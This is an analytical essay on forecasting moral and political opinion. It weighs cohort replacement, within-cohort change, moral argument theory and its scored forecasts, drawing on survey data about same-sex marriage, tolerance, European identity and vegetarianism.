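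## How much can the replacement of generations predict?

Cohort replacement happens as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. It appeals to forecasters because most of the people who will be adults in 20 years are already adults and can answer a survey today.

The classic statement of the idea is *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965), by the demographer Norman Ryder. Ryder thought that people are not very flexible once they have formed their views, so a society needs newcomers to change. If its members were immortal, he wrote, it "would resemble a stagnant pond". As Lutz points out in *Demographic Metabolism* (2012), the essay is entirely qualitative and never mentions forecasting, but Lutz and other demographers later turned the idea into a forecasting method.

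### The arithmetic of replacement

Support in the whole population is the sum, over all cohorts, of each cohort's share of the adult population times the support within it:

P = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of adults who belong to cohort i, and sᵢ is the share of that cohort who agree. If people keep their views, only the weights change, and the yearly change is roughly:

change per year ≈ turnover × (support among those entering − support among those leaving)

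Turnover is the share of adults that newcomers replace each year. If turnover is 2% and support is 40 points higher among newcomers than among the people they replace, overall support rises by 0.8 points a year.

Those numbers are realistic for same-sex marriage. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) reported 70% support among Millennials (adults born since 1980) and 31% among people born between 1928 and 1945. Millennials' share of adults grew from 9% in 2003 to 27% in 2013, about 1.8 points a year.

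But support rose by about 2.5 points a year after 2004, according to Silver, so replacement can account for only about a third of the increase. It couldn't have accounted for all of it, because at 2% turnover replacement moves opinion by at most 2 points a year, and only if every newcomer agrees and everyone who leaves disagrees. Even Silver's early state forecasts, which assumed slightly less than 2 points a year, therefore relied on many people changing their minds. Many people must also have changed their minds about the death penalty between 1972 and 1976, when support rose by an average of almost 4 points a year.

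Most opinions move much more slowly than this. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) measured the pace of change on 483 attitude questions in the General Social Survey. The average was 0.34 points a year and the median 0.24, while support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year between 1988 and 2016. A gap of 12 to 17 points between newcomers and the people they replace would produce the typical pace without anyone changing their mind.

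Unlike a trend line, the replacement formula also gives an end point. If new cohorts stop differing from the ones just before them, change slows as older cohorts die out, and opinion settles at the youngest cohorts' level. For same-sex marriage in 2013, that would have meant support leveling off at about 70% after roughly half a century. Replacement produces no change if young and old agree, as they may about digital minds.

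### Splitting past change into two parts

A decomposition estimates how much of a past change came from replacement and how much from people changing their minds. In a common version, developed by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, a regression predicts each person's answer from the survey year and their birth year. The survey-year coefficient is the yearly rise in support among people born at the same time, and multiplying it by the number of years in the period gives the within-cohort change, the part that came from people changing their minds. The birth-year coefficient is how much more supportive people are than those born a year earlier, and multiplying it by the rise in adults' average birth year gives the change from replacement.

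In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) applied this method to a General Social Survey question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Between 2002 and 2018, for example, people born a year later were 0.56 percentage points more likely to give that answer, and the average birth year rose by between 14 and 15 years. Replacement therefore contributed 8.2 points to the increase over that period.

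| Period | Total change (points) | Within cohorts | From replacement | Replacement per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 | 0.3 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 | 0.4 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 | 0.5 |

(The two parts don't add up exactly to the total, because straight lines don't fit the data perfectly.)

Replacement contributed a fairly steady 0.3 to 0.5 points a year, while within-cohort change went from about −0.3 points a year to +1.3. After 1991, therefore, the part of the change that a forecaster could have predicted was the smaller part. Someone in 1991 who projected only replacement, at its recent rate, would have forecast that about 22% would answer "not wrong at all" in 2018. Extending the overall trend would have given about 21%. Both forecasts would have been more than 35 points too low.

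The method can't fully separate the effects of growing older from the other two. The negative figure for 1973 to 1991, for example, could mean that people became less accepting as they aged, or that conditions in those years made people of all ages less accepting. The evidence favors the second explanation. In Rosenfeld's data, every generation was becoming more hostile until about 1990. Around 1992, generations whose average ages were about 20, 40 and 60 all started becoming less hostile, although they were still getting older. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77% in 1991 to 66% in 1993, which is far too fast for replacement to explain.

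### How much of the shift on same-sex marriage came from changed minds?

In published estimates, people changing their minds accounted for at least half of the shift in support for same-sex marriage after 2004, but the exact share varies. *The Big Shift* (Erickson and Trumble 2012), a report for the think tank Third Way, pooled 128,000 responses from 98 national surveys. Silver compared support by age in the 2004 and 2014 rounds of the General Social Survey. Someone born in 1978 had a 45% chance of supporting same-sex marriage in 2004 and a 63% chance in 2014.

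| Estimate | Opinion | Years | Changed minds | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erickson and Trumble | Same-sex marriage | 2004–2011 | 75% | 25% |
| Silver | Same-sex marriage | 2004–2014 | 50–67% | 33–50% |
| Kranjac and Wagmiller | Same-sex relations "not wrong at all" | 2002–2018 | 79% | 31% |

Rosenfeld cites the sociologist Dawn Baunach's estimate that replacement accounted for less than half of the change, rather than calculating his own. In *Contextualizing Change in Public Opinion*, Flores (2013) reports Baunach's estimate for marriage as about one-third nationally and cites another estimate of about half for California.

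The replacement formula makes Silver's upper figure, two-thirds from changed minds, more plausible than his lower figure of half. Support rose 26 points between the two surveys he compared, so if half of that came from replacement, it added 1.3 points a year. At 2% turnover, newcomers would have to be 65 points more supportive than the people they replaced, a much larger gap than Pew Research Center found. Erickson and Trumble's split implies that replacement added just under 0.6 points a year. This fits the 25-point gap that The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports for 2004 between people born after 1980 and those born between 1928 and 1945.

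People's own accounts also suggest that much of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds. In 2013, 14% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had changed their minds in favor of it. Opponents made up 44% of adults, and 41% of adults said they had always been opposed, so at most 3% had moved in the other direction. These answers imply a net gain of at least 11 points, compared with a total rise of 16 points since 2003. This is only a rough check, because some people may have changed their minds before 2003 and others may have misremembered what they used to think.

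### How well have replacement forecasts done?

Same-sex marriage allows a direct comparison between replacement and trend extrapolation. Gallup found 40% support in 2009. Adding 0.5 to 0.8 points a year for replacement gives 47% to 50% for 2022 and 49% to 54% for 2026. Actual support was 71% in 2022 and 65% in 2026. Projecting Silver's 2009 rate came closer in both years, even after support had started to fall. The forecast from replacement alone was closer than a forecast of no change.

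In 1955 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer made one of the earliest forecasts based on generational replacement. The year before, when fear of communism was widespread, he had surveyed Americans about whether they would let communists, atheists and other unpopular people speak in public, teach or have their books in a library. Younger and better-educated people were more tolerant, so he expected tolerance to increase as they replaced their elders. In the 1970s another sociologist, James Davis, compared Stouffer's results with the first rounds of the General Social Survey. Tolerance had increased by more than replacement and better education could explain, because people within each cohort had also become more tolerant.

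After 1972, one of these opinions changed almost exactly as a replacement model would predict. That year, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, according to The Economist. The figure was 55% among people born before 1928, 37% among those aged 27 to 44 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. If a forecaster had assumed that everyone would keep their views and that all future cohorts would resemble the youngest one, they would have predicted about 26% for 2019. The outcome was about a quarter. This is a test in hindsight, and The Economist chose the question as an extreme case. Still, it is odd that tolerance of communists grew largely through people changing their minds before 1972 and entirely through replacement afterwards. Forecasters therefore can't assume that an opinion will keep changing in the same way.

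The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made a broader forecast in the 1970s. He asked Western Europeans to choose between what he called materialist goals, such as maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and postmaterialist goals, such as protecting free speech and giving people more say. Young people, who had grown up in greater prosperity, were more often postmaterialist, and he expected their values to spread as they replaced older cohorts. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one around 1970, but by 2006 the two groups were about equal. Inglehart was right about the direction, but postmaterialists didn't become a majority because many people chose one goal of each kind. Inflation could also push all cohorts toward materialist answers in the short run.

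The most precisely scored forecast is about identity, which isn't a moral opinion but is just as easy to change. In *The demography of growing European identity* (2006), Lutz, Kritzinger and Skirbekk used surveys from 15 European Union countries that asked people whether they saw themselves only as nationals of their own country or also as European. They assumed that people would keep their identities and that each new cohort would be more European-minded than the last. In *Demographic Strengthening of European Identity* (2016), Striessnig and Lutz checked the forecast against a 2013 survey. The forecast was that 58.6% of people over 35 would have some European identity, and 57.9% did. Among people aged 15 to 24, the share was 8 to 9 points below the forecast.

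Striessnig and Lutz treat the result for people over 35 as strong confirmation that adults kept their identities during the euro crisis. The figures for individual countries make this doubtful. Between the surveys of 1996 to 2004 and the one in 2013, the share with a European identity rose from 56% to 70% in Germany and from 51% to 64% in Austria. For replacement alone to have produced Germany's rise, the share would have had to be more than 50 points higher among newcomers than among the people they replaced. In France the share fell from 68% to 62% and in Ireland from 53% to 46%, although replacement should have raised it. Many adults must have changed their answers, and the changes largely cancelled out across the 15 countries, so a forecast for Germany or Ireland alone would have been much less accurate.

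Striessnig and Lutz also conclude that forecasting each cohort separately is much more reliable than extrapolating a population's overall trend. One forecast of one identity is weak support for such a general claim, and on same-sex marriage, extrapolating the overall trend was more reliable.

It should soon be possible to score their next forecast. In *Demographic Metabolism at Work*, Striessnig and Lutz (2016) used World Values Survey answers on whether homosexuality can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and counted 5 or above as tolerant. They expected the tolerant share of Americans over 20 to rise from 62% in 2010 to 68% in 2025 if people kept their views, and to 77% if the past rise within cohorts continued. The survey's eighth wave could show which projection was closer.

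The same work shows that replacement can change opinion much more in one country than in another. Tolerance was 62% in both Japan and the United States in 2010. If people keep their views, it should reach 84% in Japan by 2040 but only 75% in the United States, because the gap between young and old is much wider in Japan.

### Do adults change their minds?

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey argue that most adults have settled views. They used General Social Survey data from people interviewed three times between 2006 and 2014. When someone's first two answers differ, the third can help show whether they changed their mind. If they did, the third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If they only waver around a settled view, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that most change in attitudes comes from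 cohort turnover, and that attitudes toward gay men and lesbians are an important exception, as Kranjac and Wagmiller report.

The Economist reached a similar result using a different method. On six of the eight questions it examined, generational replacement explained more of the change than people changing their minds, and on average its effect was about twice as large. The exceptions were same-sex marriage and legalizing marijuana.

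In some cases, though, adults of different generations have clearly changed their views together. Americans of all ages began to grow more tolerant of gay people around 1992. In Spain, tolerance of homosexuality jumped in every cohort during the 1990s and then grew mainly through replacement. American support for legalizing marijuana rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again after 1990. Replacement can't explain those reversals, because the mix of cohorts changes too slowly.

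The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even on same-sex marriage, where opinion changed faster than on almost anything else, only about one adult in seven said in 2013 that they had changed their mind in favor. So most people can have settled views while a minority who change their minds shift the national figure by more than ten points. Kiley and Vaisey's finding is about the typical question, on which opinion barely changes, while forecasters are usually more interested in the exceptions.

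Nobody has shown how to identify those exceptions in advance. Until about 1990, each generation was becoming more hostile to gay people, so a cohort analysis would have given no sign of the later shift toward acceptance. Rosenfeld notes that as late as 2008 some scholars thought same-sex marriage so unlikely that pushing for it might backfire. He suggests they thought so partly because opinion is usually stable. Flores objects to relying on replacement because older people live through the same social changes as younger people, and the theory doesn't explain why only the young should respond to them. The theory also implies that campaigners should simply wait.

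### When the young stop moving

Replacement forecasts depend on new cohorts continuing the pattern of earlier ones. This assumption failed for European identity, and the youngest American adults have now broken the pattern on same-sex marriage too. In PRRI's surveys, support among adults under 30 fell slightly between 2015 and 2025, while support among all adults rose by 12 points, so all of the growth must have come from people 30 and older. Nearly everyone under 30 in 2015 had turned 30 by 2025, so the figures for under-30s mostly compare different people at the same age.

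Someone who assumed in 2015 that each cohort would be more supportive than the last would have expected support among the under-30s to keep growing. There was already reason to doubt this assumption in the World Values Survey, where Striessnig and Lutz noticed that tolerance of homosexuality among younger Americans had hardly grown since 2000.

The slowdown among the young affects future change more than the current level of support. If 2% of the adult population is replaced each year, the 30-point gap that PRRI found between adults under 30 and those over 65 in 2015 would have added about 0.6 points a year to support, but the 6-point gap of 2025 adds only about 0.1. These age groups only roughly match the people entering and leaving the adult population. Unless the gap widens again, replacement will raise support by little more than a point over the next ten years.

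The differences between cohorts also have causes that may not last. Kranjac and Wagmiller found that controlling for characteristics such as education, political views and religious attendance cut the estimated effect of replacement between 1973 and 2018 by almost half. Part of the effect could disappear if new cohorts stop being less religious than the people they replace. This is a real possibility, because growth in the share of Americans without a religion has recently paused.

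The assumption that people keep their views has led to errors in both directions. Before 2022, many adults came to support same-sex marriage, which made replacement forecasts too low. Since then, support has fallen in Gallup's polls, although replacement should still have been pushing it up slightly. Unless the fall is partly polling error, some people must have stopped supporting same-sex marriage, which a forecast based only on births and deaths could not have predicted.

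## Can the arguments on each side predict which way opinion will move?

Trend lines and cohort models describe how opinion moves, but they don't explain why it moves toward one side. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed an explanation in 2015, called moral argument theory. They think an opinion spreads if people can justify it better than the opposite opinion by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty. Researchers can measure the size of this edge, called the opinion's argument advantage, with a survey. Forecasts based on it have beaten forecasts of no change, but in the theory's only test on future survey results, they were no more accurate on average than extrapolating the trend.

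### How arguments could move opinion

The theory borrows its categories from moral foundations research, which sorts moral arguments into a few kinds. Psychologists call arguments about harm, fairness and liberty "individualizing", because they concern what happens to individuals. They call arguments about loyalty, authority and purity "binding", because they concern the group and its ideals. In surveys, conservatives find both kinds relevant, while liberals care mostly about the individualizing kind. Eriksson and Strimling make four assumptions:

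- People hear arguments for opinions they don't hold, from each other or from the media.
- Individualizing arguments carry weight with everyone, but binding arguments only with conservatives.
- People broadly agree on which kinds of argument can support which opinion.
- People are more likely to change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind they find relevant.

Supporters of same-sex marriage, for example, mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. Only the supporters' arguments persuade liberals, so liberals move toward acceptance. Conservatives find both sides' arguments persuasive, so they move toward whichever opinion they hear defended more often. As more liberals accept same-sex marriage, conservatives hear more arguments for it and later move toward accepting it too.

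Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe this process with a simple model. A share q of the population is liberal, and a is the size of the argument advantage, between 0 and 1. At each step, a person has a small chance d of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If that opinion differs from their own, a conservative switches with probability s in either direction. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but away from it with probability only (1 − a)s. Let l, c and p be the shares of liberals, conservatives and everyone who hold the advantaged opinion. Adding up the switches gives:

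change in c = d × s × q × (l − c)

change in p = d × s × q × a × l × (1 − p)

As long as liberals and conservatives hold similar views, l is close to p, and the log-odds of total support rise by a constant amount at each step, proportional to both the argument advantage and the share of liberals. In the model, total support for the advantaged opinion can never fall, and support among conservatives can't fall while it is lower than among liberals.

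*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports an experiment with 375 Americans that tested whether the two kinds of argument persuade the people they are expected to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with nine positions, such as support for universal healthcare, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later they rated the positions again, but two of the three groups first read a short argument for each one. The table shows the average change in agreement.

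| Arguments people read | Liberals | Conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Individualizing | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Binding | −5.5 | +4.5 |

Compared with reading nothing, individualizing arguments raised agreement by about 9 points among both liberals and conservatives. Binding arguments raised it by 8 points among conservatives and had no significant effect on liberals. Some of the binding arguments were contrived (one was that universal healthcare would purify America of infectious diseases), but the same set of arguments did persuade conservatives. The experiment supports the assumption about who finds which arguments persuasive. Its bigger limitation is that participants gave their second rating right after reading, so it can't show that anyone's opinion changed for good.

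### Measuring argument advantage

To measure an argument advantage, researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favor the death penalty for murder. Each person then goes through a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and ticks the ones that justify their own answer and, separately, the ones they expect the other side to use. The researchers leave out binding arguments and count only those about harm, fairness or liberty. For each of these, they subtract the share of people who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes". It lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that "no" has the advantage.

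If 60% of people think an appeal to someone's rights can justify "yes" and 20% think it can justify "no", that argument contributes the difference, 0.40. A harm argument that people select equally often for both sides contributes zero.

Strimling and colleagues report that the scores are nearly the same whether respondents are men or women, young or old, or even supporters or opponents of the opinion. For 27 of the opinions in their 2022 forecasts, they put each question to only about 100 people.

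### Turning it into a forecast

The forecast needs two formulas:

c = α + β × AA

L(target) = L(now) + c × years

Here AA is the argument advantage, c is now the yearly drift in log-odds, and L is the log-odds of the share who agree. Strimling and colleagues estimated how fast each opinion had drifted in the General Social Survey, then found α and β by fitting a straight line relating those drifts to the argument advantages. With data up to 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. An opinion with no argument advantage should therefore stay where it is, and one with an advantage of 0.10 should gain 0.024 in log-odds a year, or about 0.6 percentage points when support is near 50%. The method still needs past polls to set the general speed of change, but it doesn't need a past trend for the particular opinion.

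The view that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all" makes a good example. According to the answer counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex*, 56.6% held it in 2018. (These are raw counts, so they differ slightly from the weighted 58.3% that Kranjac and Wagmiller used.) Assume an argument advantage of 0.30:

- The yearly drift is 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072.
- The log-odds in 2018 are ln(0.566 / 0.434) = 0.265.
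- Three years later they are 0.265 + 3 × 0.072 = 0.481, or 61.8%.
- By 2030 they are 0.265 + 12 × 0.072 = 1.129, or 75.6%.

The raw figure for 2021 was 62.1%. This figure is not evidence for the theory, because an advantage of roughly 0.30 is needed to produce the opinion's actual rise since 1991.

Strimling and colleagues use calendar years for both the starting point and the target, so the drift is per year, even though the survey usually runs every two years. Someone who mistook it for the drift per survey round would forecast only 59.2% for 2021.

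### How well would it have worked before 2018?

Strimling and colleagues first checked how well the method would have predicted 63 opinions in 2018 from earlier starting points. The table gives the mean squared deviation for each method.

| Forecast made from | Argument advantage | Trend extrapolation | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
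| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

Over eight years, forecasts based on argument advantage typically missed by about 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for trend extrapolation and 6.7 for forecasts of no change. Over two years, argument advantage and trend extrapolation were almost equally accurate. One would expect this if arguments push opinion steadily in one direction while polling error and news events add noise, because the noise matters less over a longer period.

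Some of the improvement over trend extrapolation may not come from knowing the arguments. A trend estimated from a few polls on one question is noisy, while α and β are estimated from dozens of questions at once. A forecaster could also reduce the noise by moving each trend partway toward the average trend. Strimling and colleagues didn't include that method in their comparison, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the arguments.

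This was also not a real forecast, because Strimling and colleagues already knew how opinion had moved. They estimated α and β only from data available at each starting point, but the surveys of arguments came later.

### The 2021 test

To test the theory, Strimling and colleagues registered forecasts before the next General Social Survey results came out. They would count the theory as successful if its forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change. The pandemic delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, so they made each predicted change 50% larger to cover three years instead of two. The new survey included 60 of their questions.

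| | Argument advantage | Trend extrapolation | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared deviation, all 60 questions | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| Mean squared deviation, without 14 questions | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| Direction right, all 60 questions | 68% | 60% | |
| Direction right, without 14 questions | 76% | 61% | |

The theory narrowly passed its test. Its forecasts beat a forecast of no change by 3.0, more than sampling error would explain, but only tied with trend extrapolation. Strimling and colleagues had expected the difference between forecasts based on argument advantage and those based on trends to be too small to detect over such a short period.

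They then removed 14 questions on police violence, the treatment of Black Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who want a military takeover. The protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the Capitol could have shifted opinion on all of them. The explanation is plausible, but removing the questions was not part of the registered plan, and it helped the theory more than its rival. The percentages imply that argument advantage got the direction right on only about 6 of the 14 questions, while trend extrapolation got about 8 right. A forecaster in 2018 couldn't have known which questions to leave out, so the results for all 60 are the better guide to how useful the method is.

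The theory correctly predicted the direction of change on about 41 of the 60 questions, and trend extrapolation did so on about 36. These scores are weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would provide, because the questions cover only 21 themes and several ask about the same issue, such as abortion.

On individual questions, the theory often predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated the change. Opinion on spanking moved by nearly 12 points in three years, and the forecast based on arguments was almost 10 points off. On marijuana, the theory's forecast was off by 5.5 points and trend extrapolation by 4.4. Across all 60 questions, the theory's forecasts explained 13% of the variation in how much opinion changed, compared with 11% for trend extrapolation.

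In *The triumph of secular individualism*, a 2022 press release from the researchers' own Institute for Futures Studies, Strimling said the model did "considerably better than all known methods". The results support that claim for the longer forecasts in the check on past data, but not for the only forecast made in advance.

### The forecasts to 2030

Strimling and colleagues also published forecasts for 102 opinions, for every second year up to 2030. Nobody seems to have published scores for these forecasts beyond 2021, although the General Social Survey completed rounds in 2022 and 2024. An undated policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies reports only the 2021 results. The later rounds matter because Strimling and colleagues expected the difference between argument advantage and trend extrapolation to become detectable from 2022 on.

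Answers to the question on same-sex relations give a hint of how a forecast might score. In raw counts, the share answering "not wrong at all" went from 62.1% in 2021 to 61.2% in 2022, when a constant upward drift would have raised it by more than a point. A difference that small could easily be noise. But Gallup found that the share calling gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 62% in 2026.

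The press release also predicts that spanking will become a marginal position "soon" and that the view of abortion as a right will win "eventually", but it gives no date for scoring either prediction. The prediction about parental leave is better because it has a deadline. Most Americans rejected an equal split of leave between parents, and the institute expected a majority to support it within 15 years, or by 2037.

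### Moral change in 94 societies

The 2025 study tested whether argument advantage can account for moral change around the world. Strimling and colleagues took 33 moral issues from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the International Social Survey Programme. Together, the surveys covered 94 societies, although no society had data on every issue. To measure argument advantage, the researchers surveyed 628 Americans and 337 Greeks, and the two groups' scores were almost identical.

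Opinion tended to move faster on issues with a larger argument advantage. In two preregistered analyses, the correlation between argument advantage and the worldwide rate of change was 0.87 across 10 issues from the two values surveys and 0.54 across 15 issues from the Social Survey Programme. Across all 33 issues it was 0.63, so argument advantage explained about 40% of the variation. Opinions with better binding arguments tended to lose support (a correlation of −0.65). Change toward the advantaged side was faster in societies where people rely more on individualizing arguments, as the model predicts.

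The prediction failed most clearly on immigrants' rights. People thought that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty strongly favored giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens. This opinion's argument advantage of 0.47 was the second largest of the 33 opinions, behind only the acceptance of homosexuality. Support should therefore have risen quickly, but it fell by 0.24 in log-odds per decade, enough to take an opinion from 50% to 44% in ten years.

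Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration made people worry about its economic and social consequences, a worry that a list of moral arguments doesn't capture. They may well be right, but a forecaster would have needed to predict both the rise in immigration and the reaction to it.

The theory also got the direction wrong on parents beating their children. Acceptance rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, even though the arguments were clearly against it. Across all the available data, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 of the 30 issues where neither the argument advantage nor the change in opinion was zero, which is a modest result. On many of the other 11, opinion barely moved or the argument advantage was close to zero, so the theory did better on issues where it predicted a large change.

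### Were the arguments the same fifty years ago?

Strimling and colleagues measured arguments recently and used them to explain changes that began decades earlier. This would be fine if arguments stayed the same, as the theory assumes, but people who have watched one side win have also heard its arguments for years. Today most people can easily name a fairness argument for same-sex marriage. In 1975 some people might never have heard one, and might have thought that harm was an argument against it. In that case the change in opinion would partly explain the argument advantage.

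The evidence against this worry is indirect. Older and younger people give almost the same scores, but older people also know which way opinion moved. The worldwide pattern of change was similar in earlier and later periods (a correlation of 0.66 across 25 issues), which is consistent with stable arguments but also with any other steady cause. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable.

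*Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem. It found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and past trends in opinion on 35 American policies. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018, and support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018. In both cases the arguments favored the side that gained support, but the researchers measured them after opinion had moved. Only the 2021 test avoids this problem, so its modest result should count for more than the high correlations.

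Arguments can also change. If opponents of an opinion find a convincing argument from fairness, the opinion's advantage shrinks, and forecasts based on the old measurement will be too high.

### What if circumstances change?

The theory leaves out court rulings, campaigns, party leaders and economic conditions. Strimling and colleagues argue that these affect opinion temporarily, while arguments keep moving it the same way and so should determine its long-term direction.

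The recent decline in support for same-sex marriage is a hard case for this view. Acceptance has one of the largest argument advantages on record, so in the model total support can't fall. Conservative support can't fall either, because liberals are more supportive. Yet Republican support has dropped sharply since 2022, while Democratic support has held steady. (Party and ideology aren't the same thing, but the mismatch is too large for that to explain.)

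*A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) predicts that the gap between liberals and conservatives will grow and then shrink, because liberals change their opinions first and conservatives follow. But under this theory the gap grows because liberals move ahead of conservatives, whereas since 2022 it has grown because Republicans have reversed direction.

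The decline may be temporary, and a defender could reasonably blame a hostile political campaign. But a defender can call any reversal temporary if nobody says how long it may last. The published forecasts for 2030 provide a reasonable deadline.

### Is it more than a bet on the liberal side?

Most of the data come from decades in which moral opinion was becoming more liberal. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* (2025) reviewed 19 issues, most of them tracked since the early 2000s. On every issue, opinion either became more liberal or did not change significantly. Anyone who always predicted that the liberal side would gain would have looked like a good forecaster.

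The side with the argument advantage is usually also the liberal side. In the 2023 study, argument advantage had a correlation of 0.80 with how much more liberals than conservatives supported a policy, almost the same as its correlation with the trend in opinion. Eriksson and colleagues think arguments explain both the political gap and the trend. But a forecaster could have predicted many of the same movements just by asking which side liberals were on. The 2022 forecasts would have been more convincing if they had also been shown to outperform a rule that moves every opinion toward the liberal side at the same average speed.

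The best evidence for the theory is that it also predicts which opinions move fastest. Around the world, acceptance of homosexuality has an argument advantage of 0.57 and rose by 0.64 in log-odds per decade, while acceptance of abortion has an advantage of 0.20 and rose by 0.24. Always predicting a shift toward the liberal side wouldn't explain that difference. But the pattern isn't reliable for single issues. Acceptance of soft drugs has an advantage of only 0.23 but rose by 0.53.

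A period of conservative change would test the theory much better, and one may have begun. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) reports that acceptance of five of 20 behaviors, including birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage, fell significantly in a single year. Acceptance of abortion was 49%, down from 54% in 2024. Not all opinion is becoming more conservative, since acceptance of the death penalty and of medical testing on animals is at a record low. Correctly predicting which opinions resist the conservative change would be much stronger evidence for the theory than another decade of liberal change.

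The theory also applies more narrowly than its general form suggests. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' policy brief, the model is meant for moral questions and isn't suited to forecasting opinion on economics or technology.

### Bentham and future-proof ethics

A related idea in philosophy is to use a moral theory to anticipate later opinion. In *Future-Proof Ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explored how to make moral judgments that would still look good after further moral progress. He proposed applying a few principles consistently, focusing on how much one's choices benefit others, and counting the interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

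Karnofsky's main historical example is Bentham, who reasoned in much this way in the eighteenth century. Around 1785 Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was not published until 1978. He also held that animals are entitled to protection because they can suffer. These are arguments from harm and liberty, so someone who measured argument advantage in Bentham's time by surveying only Bentham would have picked the side that gained ground two centuries later, but would not have known how long it would take.

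Such examples are selected for their success, just as famous forecasts are. Bentham wrote about many subjects, and some of his conclusions have aged badly. He designed a system of workhouses in which a private company would confine the poor and profit from their labor, and he was willing to allow torture in some circumstances. A fair test of his method would count these conclusions too, and compare his record with those of contemporaries who reasoned differently. Bentham's record might still be better than theirs, but a few famous successes can't establish that.

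Karnofsky's goal also differs from a forecaster's. He was looking for judgments that hold up after moral progress, and the public could move in a direction he wouldn't regard as progress. If later generations rejected one of his conclusions, he could reply that they were wrong, but a forecast that they would accept it would still have failed.

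## Why did one change outrun its forecasts and the other fall short?

Campaigners for same-sex marriage and for vegetarianism could both appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, but only the marriage campaigners won over most of the public. The clearest difference is how much people have to give up to make each change. But this doesn't explain why support for same-sex marriage rose so quickly. The usual explanations are contact with gay people, people revealing opinions they had been hiding, and signals from party leaders and courts.

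### Cost to the supporter

Most people can start supporting same-sex marriage without changing much about how they live. A person who decides that eating meat is wrong has to act on that belief at every meal or live with the inconsistency.

Most people who try a vegetarian diet give it up. Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, surveyed more than 11,000 American adults for its *Study of Current and Former Vegetarians and Vegans* (Asher, 2014). The group's *How Many Former Vegetarians and Vegans Are There?* reports that 2% were vegetarian or vegan and another 10% had been but had stopped. By Faunalytics' estimate, 84% of those who had ever taken up the diet had dropped it.

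Of the people who went back to eating meat, 34% had lasted three months or less, and 53% had lasted less than a year. But even among those who lasted at least a year without meat, about 70% had gone back to eating it. The main reasons people gave for quitting were dissatisfaction with the food (32%) and health (26%), according to Faunalytics.

The share of vegetarians can stay flat even while many people take up the diet, because so many others quit. In the long run, the share equals the percentage of adults who start each year multiplied by the average number of years they continue. For example, if 1% start each year and continue for four years on average, the share settles at 4%. A forecaster who counted only new vegetarians would have expected growth.

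People who came to support same-sex marriage were much less likely to change back. In Pew Research Center's 2013 survey, far more adults had moved toward support than away from it.

The votes for bigger cages in Massachusetts and California are better evidence that people's support for a change depends on how much they have to give up, because most of the people who backed them went on eating the same animals. Bigger cages make eggs a little more expensive but don't require anyone to stop eating eggs.

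It also matters who has to give something up. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives smoking in public places as an example of a norm that shifted. Quitting is hard for smokers, but most adults didn't smoke, so they could turn against smoking in public without giving anything up. A majority against eating meat would have to include many people who eat it.

However, moral opinions don't always change quickly when changing them takes little personal sacrifice. The political scientist Ryan Burge compared same-sex marriage with other moral questions in the General Social Survey. In 1973, 46% of Americans wanted to make pornography illegal for everyone, and the share fell by only 13 points over the next 45 years. Rosenfeld reports that support for legal abortion when a poor woman can't afford more children was 49% in 1972 and 44% in 2016. Changing one's mind on these questions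 takes about as little sacrifice as changing it on same-sex marriage.

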